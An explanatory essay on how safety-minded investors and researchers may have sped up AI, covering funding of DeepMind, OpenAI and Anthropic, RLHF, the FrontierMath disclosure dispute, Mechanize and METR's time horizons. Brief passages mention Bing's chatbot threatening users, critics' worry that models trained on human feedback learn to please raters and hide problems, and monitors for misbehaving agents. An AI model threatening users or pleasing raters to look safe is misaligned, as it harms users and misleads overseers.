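Hassabis met Shane Legg in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, according to TIME. They and Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, set out to build artificial general intelligence, which few investors then took seriously.

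DeepMind's founders found an investor through the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit, which the venture capitalist Peter Thiel funded. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke there in August 2010, mainly to get a minute with Thiel, as Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*. He had prepared for the meeting for a year and opened with a remark about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, according to a New York Times account relayed by Business Insider. DT Next credits Yudkowsky with introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. DeepMind went on to raise £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

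People who wanted AI to be safe had helped an AI company find an investor, Thiel, who did not share Yudkowsky's fears. At the 2009 summit, Thiel had said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, a runaway improvement in machine intelligence, taking too long to arrive.

The introduction may have mattered a great deal. *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would. By late 2012 he declined to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. If that is right, DeepMind could have replaced him far more easily in 2012 than in 2010, so his small investment may have brought AI forward by more than some of the much larger ones that came later.

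Tallinn invested in DeepMind after Thiel, through a fund that joined the second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also served on DeepMind's board. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, which would make a 1% stake worth about $6 million.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

By 2015 people with much more money had begun to worry about AI. That January the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people concerned about the technology's risks. Elon Musk attended and soon after gave the institute $10 million for safety research. In December he and Sam Altman launched OpenAI.

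The same worries clearly led to OpenAI, though it would be too much to say that the conference did. In a May 2015 email that came out in Musk's lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. DT Next reports that Altman has also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". This was not entirely a compliment, since Altman wrote in the same post that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate the technology.

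Other motives were less idealistic. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and lost to Google, and according to *Book review* he was still bitter a year later. Hassabis had wanted the best researchers to work on a single team, a little like the Manhattan Project. He invited Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Mallaby, they used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to set up a competitor, so the meeting helped to start the race Hassabis had hoped to avoid.

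Safety funders were not OpenAI's main source of money. Tallinn offered to support its safety research but gave it nothing, and Open Philanthropy's grant came more than a year after the launch.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part.

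Tallinn knew Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and got in touch as soon as he heard about the new company. He led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Tallinn told Semafor that he was glad to see a company focused on safety, but also thought "this is proliferation".

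He had reason to think so, because Anthropic had never planned to study only small models. Anthropic (2021) announced that it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" to develop large AI systems that people could steer and understand.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round in 2022. FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million raised. The other investors Anthropic listed included Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Anthropic had only about 40 staff at the time, so most of the money was presumably for computing. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers.

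Anthropic's founders said they didn't want to lead the AI race. In a 2022 interview, Dario Amodei said the company needed models close to the state of the art because some safety problems appear only in such models. But he said it shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than other organisations or stir up excitement about them. This statement of intent wasn't binding, and Anthropic now sells some of the most capable models in the world.

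Many people in the safety movement had supported the company on roughly those early terms. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical essay, says that prominent figures urged engineers to apply and that allied billionaires invested. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community.

### How much time did the money buy?

An investment accelerates AI only if the company would otherwise have had less money, and only if its progress affects the whole field. A rough estimate needs three numbers:

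- *p* is the chance that other investors would have supplied the same money on similar terms.
- *T* is how many months the company would have lost without it.
- *s* is the share of that delay that would have reached the field as a whole, since rivals would have kept working.

The expected acceleration is (1 − *p*) × *T* × *s*.

For example, if Anthropic spent $25 million a month, FTX's $500 million funded 20 months of work. If there was an 80% chance that someone else would have provided the money, and a ten-month delay at Anthropic would have delayed the field by one month, then the expected acceleration of the field is 0.2 × 20 × 0.1 = 0.4 months, or about 12 days.

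The answer changes a lot under less comfortable assumptions. The table applies the same formula to both rounds and assumes that the first had to last a year, because the second came about a year later. All the values of *p*, *T* and *s* are guesses.

| Money | *p* | *T* | *s* | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, $124 million, easily replaced | 90% | 12 months | 10% | 0.12 months (4 days) |
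| First round, harder to replace | 50% | 12 months | 30% | 1.8 months |
| FTX's $500 million, easily replaced | 80% | 20 months | 10% | 0.4 months (12 days) |
| FTX's $500 million, harder to replace | 40% | 20 months | 30% | 3.6 months |

The estimates for the two rounds can't simply be added, because a company that failed to raise its first round might never have reached its second. The values of *T* are probably too high, since a company short of money would cut its spending before it stopped work.

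Tallinn believes *p* was high for the first round. He has written that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories Anthropic would have had venture capital from the start, as several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did. He thinks the founders avoided venture capitalists because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. He has an interest in believing that *p* was high, but Schmidt's investment supports his view because it shows that the company could attract investors from outside the safety movement. *p* was probably lower for FTX's money. Few investors would have put half a billion dollars into a company of 40 people with no product, and technology shares were falling that spring.

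The value of *s* is harder to guess, because a company can speed up its rivals without being ahead of them. According to *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If this sped up the whole field by three months, and there was a 10% chance that Anthropic would not have existed without its safety-minded investors, those investors' share of the acceleration is 0.3 months, or 1.5 months if the chance was 50%.

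The calculation also leaves out staff. Tallinn concedes that having safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit at first. Some of those recruits would otherwise have joined other AI companies, and some might never have worked on large models. The departure of Anthropic's founders must also have slowed OpenAI, at least for a while.

#### The price of being replaceable

A high *p* also creates a problem for the investor's side of the argument. If other people were waiting to invest, Tallinn's money hardly accelerated Anthropic, but the founders also had little reason to give him anything in return. An investor can demand strict conditions only when the company would struggle to find the money elsewhere, and in that case the money does speed the company up. Taking a careless investor's place may still help a little, because a careful investor is less likely to push for faster releases.

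An early test of Tallinn's influence came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Anthropic didn't sign it, and its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor he was disappointed.

### A race to the top?

Anthropic defends its existence by saying it has sought to create what a spokesperson described to Nolan as "a race to the top on safety", in which rivals have to match its precautions.

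Tallinn offers some support for the idea that safety gives companies an advantage. He told Hsu that leaders who admit AI could be catastrophic have more legitimacy with their staff, many of whom understand the danger. He thinks this may partly explain why Mark Zuckerberg, whose company has been more dismissive of such risks, ended up paying billions for talent. But when a reputation for safety attracts excellent engineers, it also helps the company develop AI faster.

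The best example of rivals copying Anthropic is the frontier safety policy, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within a year. Filters against biological weapons may be another example, since OpenAI introduced comparable safeguards two months after Anthropic switched on its full set. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI, but it would probably have added the safeguards anyway, because its own policy already called for them once a model became dangerous enough.

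Companies have been readier to copy precautions that let them keep releasing models than to stand by their promises to pause.

Competition has also made companies hurry. After consumers took to ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. A few months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". According to Tallinn, Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, to work on safety. But it released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

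The release of ChatGPT is a problem for Anthropic's early strategy. Anthropic had kept its chatbot private, as would be expected of a company that wanted to avoid a race, but a rumour that it was about to release one still made OpenAI hurry to release ChatGPT. However, the people who built Claude might have built much the same thing if they had stayed at OpenAI, and Altman might have released it just as early.

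In April 2026 Anthropic held back its most capable model, Claude Mythos, from general release. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies won't regulate themselves, and hoped it would take some pressure off other companies. But holding back a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than not training it, because the company can still use it for its own research.

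#### What the backers think now

Tallinn was publicly expressing doubts by 2023, when he told Semafor that "Plan A failed." He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than the other AI companies he had seen, but he said of the dangerous work itself, "I'm not sure if anyone should be" doing it. He wanted governments to cap the computing power companies could use to train new models.

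He has stopped short of saying that he shouldn't have invested. He has written that the world would not obviously be better if he had turned Anthropic down, although the difference might still become apparent. In 2026 he told Hsu that in AI safety "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that people can be fairly sure of having an effect without knowing whether it is good or bad. This claim is more modest than Anthropic's and fits the evidence better.

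Hassabis sounds more pessimistic than Anthropic about how AI companies affect one another. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that at a Stanford event he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and called for regulation that could keep up with the technology. Tallinn says Hassabis and Dario Amodei both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026, but he thinks neither could slow down alone without dropping out of the race.

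### What control the investors kept

The people who financed these companies to make AI safer kept very little control over them. DeepMind's early investors had no further say once Google bought the company, though Hodson reports that they made a 5,000% return. Hassabis negotiated a legal agreement that protected the founders' influence, but only over any future artificial general intelligence, which it put under an ethics board that reportedly included all three of them.

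*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on Hassabis's recent proposals, claims that he sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nothing like Google's present military work would happen. It says Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. The commentary draws on the account of Alex Turner, who tried to stop the agreement and resigned. If the claim about the sale is accurate, the condition held only while Google was willing to honour it.

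OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its first donors received no shares, and the lawsuit brought by Musk, the most prominent of them, failed.

Tallinn chose not to take a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would create a conflict of interest and interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board but left in 2024, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust began to choose directors. Tallinn told Hsu that individual investors have had less say as the company has grown, and that he had little to do with the decision to hold back Mythos. He answered "I don't think I can make them" when Hsu's colleague asked about his influence over the companies he had backed.

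FTX had even less say, although it invested four times as much money as the whole first round raised. Its Anthropic shares carried no votes, and its bankruptcy administrators sold them in 2024 to repay creditors. Anthropic's founders now hold most of the general vote, so even if all the early investors agreed that the company should stop, they could not outvote the founders.

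## Technical help that also makes AI more capable

Early investors gave Anthropic money it could spend on almost anything. Outsiders have also given AI companies methods and tests, some of which can be used for nearly as many purposes. Environmental groups have had less of this problem because the inventions they want from companies mostly serve one purpose.

### Climate patents after campaigns and partnerships

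In *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation* (2025), Odziemkowska and Zhu studied whether environmental groups change what companies invent. According to a summary by the business school Católica Lisbon, they combined Odziemkowska's records of dealings between such groups and large US companies with counts of patents related to air pollution, alternative energy and energy efficiency.

The researchers took companies that had faced a climate campaign or joined a climate partnership and compared them to companies that had done neither, matching the two groups on past climate inventions and past dealings with environmental groups. Suppose two utilities each file five climate patents a year and have equally bad relations with environmentalists, and activists then campaign against only one of them over its emissions. The other utility's later patents give a rough idea of what the first would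 have patented without the campaign.

In a preliminary draft of the study, Odziemkowska and Zhu estimated that companies filed 7% more patents on the disputed issue in the year after a hostile campaign. Companies that collaborated with a group had 12% more novel patents (roughly, patents that combine knowledge from fields the company doesn't usually draw on). The published version reports both patterns, but the explanation for the first changed, so it is less well established than the pattern itself. The draft attributed the increase to managers taking risks because they feared losses, while the published version attributes it to campaigns drawing managers' attention to the issue.

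Matching can't account for plans that nobody recorded. Rotman Insights Hub's *When opposites attract* reports that research managers told Odziemkowska they watch activists because activism predicts what customers will want. If so, some companies may already have been moving into a technology. Chevron filed 30 green patents in 2010, up from an average of 18 a year, after Greenpeace's lawsuits and protests in 2009. Chevron had probably begun some of that research earlier, since a year is a short time to invent anything. The power company Allegheny Energy is a more convincing example of activists' influence. It applied for patents on curbing sulphur dioxide two years after activists targeted it over pollution, having applied for none on air emissions or climate change in the previous two decades.

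Both effects were smaller when a collaboration followed a campaign against the company. Odziemkowska and Zhu suggest that companies in this position may want a partner more for its reputation than its knowledge. That fits the evidence that companies use partnerships to calm protest.

More invention suited the environmental groups because the companies invented things like Chevron's patented method for separating carbon dioxide from flue gas, which is useful mainly for cutting emissions. Oil companies can also pump captured carbon dioxide into old wells to get more oil out, but a better filter doesn't usually make a power station more dangerous. In AI, safety groups worry about the product itself, so help that makes it work better may add to the danger.

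### Training from human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common there. RLHF teaches it to give the kind of answer people want.

People first compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual version, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), or about 73% for scores of 2 and 1. The developer then trains the language model by trial and error to write answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its original version, because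 otherwise it tends to write strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Paul Christiano began writing about this approach in 2015 and working on it at OpenAI in 2017. He wanted AI systems to learn aims that nobody can write down as a formula. He also saw the approach as a first step toward supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human judgements from the start instead of simulated ones. A colleague, Geoffrey Irving, started a larger team on language models in 2018, and some of its members later turned the results into products.

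#### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its release. One critic of Christiano's work attributed most of this success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable.

Christiano thought a free, simple chat window had mattered more, along with improvements in the underlying model that the public hadn't noticed. He believed OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model on examples of good conversations.

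The evidence on how much human feedback improved the models is mixed. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released two models for developers that differed mainly in their final training. It trained the earlier one to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly. For the later one, it added the reward model and trial and error. Christiano said that side-by-side comparisons showed a real but modest improvement. However, the earlier model had also learned from people's ratings, so the comparisons probably understate the full contribution of human feedback.

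The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft skipped the reward-model stage. If that guess was right, companies may have needed that stage to make a chatbot they could sell.

#### Days or weeks

Christiano's "wild guess" is that his work at OpenAI sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. He thought this might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

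The estimates for ChatGPT are larger. The critic guessed that the world invested $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought the extra money sped up advanced AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's figure by that range gives 3 to 10 weeks, only part of which would be due to RLHF.

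The two are closer than the tone of their argument suggests. They disagree more about whether ChatGPT started a race between Google and Microsoft that might otherwise have begun later or gone more slowly. Christiano thought people would soon have noticed what the models could do anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He was judging his own work, but he published his reasoning in enough detail for critics to challenge it.

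Christiano argued that researchers need to build simple safety methods before they can find out how those methods fail. More ambitious proposals use the same components. He also thought that holding RLHF back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then cause a more sudden jump. Critics worry that RLHF hides problems, since a model that has learned to please its raters can look safer than it is.

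They also objected that if someone else would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little for safety. He replied that doing something earlier, and in a different way, matters a lot in research. That is true of RLHF's commercial benefits as well as its safety lessons.

Safety researchers clearly influenced OpenAI when it adopted RLHF, but they did not constrain it. OpenAI gave up very little, because customers liked the result, and that appeal also made the method likely to speed up the business.

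### FrontierMath

Tests can help a developer too. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a test made up of new, unpublished mathematics problems that would take a specialist hours or even days to solve. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI announced on December 20 that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. Epoch did not disclose until that day that OpenAI had supported the test.

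A contractor then complained online that Epoch had kept information from the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would see only the problems in that set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study the problems and keep them from its rivals.

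#### What the mathematicians knew

The contributors had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email, to keep them from leaking. Many contributors didn't know that an AI company already had access to the problems.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had asked for permission to disclose it before the November announcement but got permission only before the December one. But the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that some AI company was paying. Epoch had told a few of them, without naming OpenAI, and had no system for telling the rest.

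This mattered even if OpenAI never misused the problems. Some mathematicians would probably have refused to help an AI company, and others might have charged it more than they would charge a nonprofit. They couldn't make either choice without knowing who the customer was.

#### Did OpenAI gain an unfair advantage?

OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems, but only verbally. A developer can also use a test to improve its models without training on it. If its researchers have the test and try 200 small changes to their training method, they can score all 200 versions and keep the best ones, whereas they might get only one score a few times a year if an outsider held the test. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but the statement did not cover other models.

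The public version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it, according to Dataconomy. OpenAI had used more computing power to get its higher December score, and had also published a lower score then that matched Epoch's. The gap between Epoch's score and OpenAI's higher one therefore isn't good evidence that the answers had leaked into training.

Epoch AI has since compared how OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on problems Epoch has held out. It reports the results in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems.

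| Model and problem set | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 problems | 50% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, the models should have scored higher on the problems whose solutions it had. On Tier 4, they scored lower on those problems. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on them, but with only 53 held-out problems, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The held-out problems might also be easier or harder than the others. Epoch could check this by comparing how Google's or Anthropic's models, which have never had the solutions, score on the two sets of problems.

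In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of the problems that addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. All the scores in the table came from the older version.

#### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It now lists its larger funders and clients, and states on the test's results page that OpenAI paid for the test and has exclusive access to part of it.

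Epoch AI's next mathematics test had different terms. It consists of unsolved problems, each with a verifier, a program that checks proposed answers. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the pilot, and Epoch promised in *FrontierMath* to offer everyone access to the verifiers on the same terms. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the test, and OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026.

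These changes deal with the secrecy and exclusive access, but a developer can still use the test to improve its models. It can even use a verifier as an automatic grader for training, though unsolved problems are poor training material because nearly every attempt fails.

Epoch AI describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good and accepts that many of its projects may advance the technology. It chooses them mainly to improve public understanding. It also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. Some contributors had apparently assumed they were helping to build a warning system, perhaps because much of Epoch's money comes from safety funders. Coefficient Giving had granted it about $13 million by the end of March 2025 and gave it another $22.7 million in October 2026.

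### From Epoch to Mechanize

On April 17, 2025, about three months after his apology, Besiroglu announced a company called Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that they would develop simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They wanted this to happen as soon as possible and expected it to bring abundance and much higher living standards. They put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, their figure for total wages worldwide.

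Fortune reported that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called Besiroglu "a traitor". Another critic saw the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been directly helping to develop more capable AI.

Mechanize now builds practice environments and sells them to leading AI companies. In one, a model might have to find a bug in an application or build a new feature. A grader scores the result, and the AI company uses the scores to train the model. Mechanize is focusing on software engineering for now, but its long-term goal is still to automate all valuable work. Investors paid $9.1 million for a small stake in April 2026, valuing the company at $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, a page that collects company announcements.

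Researchers who know how to test AI can move into this business easily, because tests and practice environments both need realistic tasks and a reliable way to grade them. The main difference is whether the developer uses the grades to measure the model or to train it.

Even so, the founders' move doesn't show that Epoch was secretly working for AI companies. People take skills from one employer to the next, and other firms sell similar environments, so developers would have bought them from someone. FrontierMath is better evidence for the critics, because Epoch built it under contract for a developer. Safety funders did help pay for Epoch, where the three founders learned about AI progress, and funders can't control what people do with that knowledge after they leave.

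### Who uses a public capability test?

METR's best-known measurement could help developers and investors as well as the public. METR records how long skilled people take to do each of its tasks, most of them in software. It then plots a model's success rate against that time and finds the point where the rate falls to 50%, which it calls the model's time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model could do about half of the tasks that take a person that long, though it didn't necessarily work for that long itself.

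Time horizons originally doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, put the figure at about three and a half months for more recent models. A five-hour horizon would reach 40 hours, a normal working week, in 21 months at the slower rate and in less than 11 at the faster one. That difference would be relevant to anyone deciding whether to pay for a new data centre, and Wall Street investors do follow METR's numbers, according to a New York Times story summarised in Ben's Bites' *A look at the AI nonprofit METR*. Epoch has also done research for the investment firm Sequoia and consulted for the hedge fund Bridgewater.

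Nobody seems to have measured how much money any of this brought into AI, and investors can also look at the companies' fast-growing revenue. But a chart from METR, a nonprofit, may persuade them more than a company's own claims, because METR isn't selling anything. That makes its independence valuable to the industry as well as to the industry's critics.

Developers use test scores in advertising, as OpenAI did when it promoted GPT-5.2 partly on its record FrontierMath score. It is less clear whether they build models to do well on particular public tests. One employee of a frontier developer wrote that outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about such scores, since ordinary customers don't know them. The employee said that developers want models that can do long tasks, but not because of METR's chart. That is plausible, because an agent that can work on software for a day is worth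 a lot of money.

A developer could still raise its score without meaning to. A critic of the measure noted that the best models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours. METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were publicly known. A company that trained its models on similar work would do well on those tasks even if the models had improved less elsewhere.

METR (2026) warns against reading too much into the numbers. Its tasks are self-contained, for instance, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Measuring the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no grading errors. Investors who want to know when AI can replace workers would need measurements at a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%.

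#### The case for measuring anyway

Defenders of these tests say the public needs the measurements no matter who else uses them. Developers already test their models internally and know roughly what those models can do. If METR and Epoch stopped publishing, developers would lose some good publicity and an outside check on their methods. Lawmakers and journalists would lose much more, because they would have to rely on the companies' own announcements.

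The o3 episode supports this argument. OpenAI announced a score of 25%, and many people assumed that the product released later could do as well. They learned that it couldn't because an independent group could run the same test on it. OpenAI had paid for the test, but it was still useful for this check.

The argument justifies publishing scores for finished models, but not giving a developer the problems and solutions. The public learned nothing from OpenAI's private access. But Epoch might not have had the money to build the test without granting that access, and the public would have learned less about the best models from an easier test. Other funders could remove this dilemma by paying for such tests, as Schmidt Sciences did for the pilot of Epoch's next one.

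### Telling safety help from general help

Before helping a developer, a safety group could ask whether a company with no interest in safety would also want the help. OpenAI's customers wanted the models RLHF produced, and developers pay Mechanize for realistic tasks. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons does little for most customers and probably annoys some legitimate biologists. A company might want the filter as protection against lawsuits, but the filter won't make the model better at writing software.

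It also matters whether the developer can use the help while it is training a model. A large set of difficult problems with answers gives researchers a score to improve, whereas a list of holes in the system OpenAI uses to spot misbehaving agents does not. Epoch can limit this by withholding the solutions to some problems, but the developer can still use the rest. A written ban on using those to train models or choose between versions would give Epoch something to enforce, though it would still struggle to detect a breach.

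Epoch tries to charge clients at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise the clients' work. That keeps donors' money from directly helping OpenAI, but OpenAI can use the test in the same ways however much it paid.

Almost any safety help can speed a company up a little. If a developer can catch misbehaving agents more reliably, it may let more of them work unsupervised, including on research into the next model. But at least this speedup comes from solving a problem that gave the company a reason to be careful. A safety group could reduce the speedup by agreeing with the developer beforehand on which uses of agents will stay off limits even after monitoring improves.
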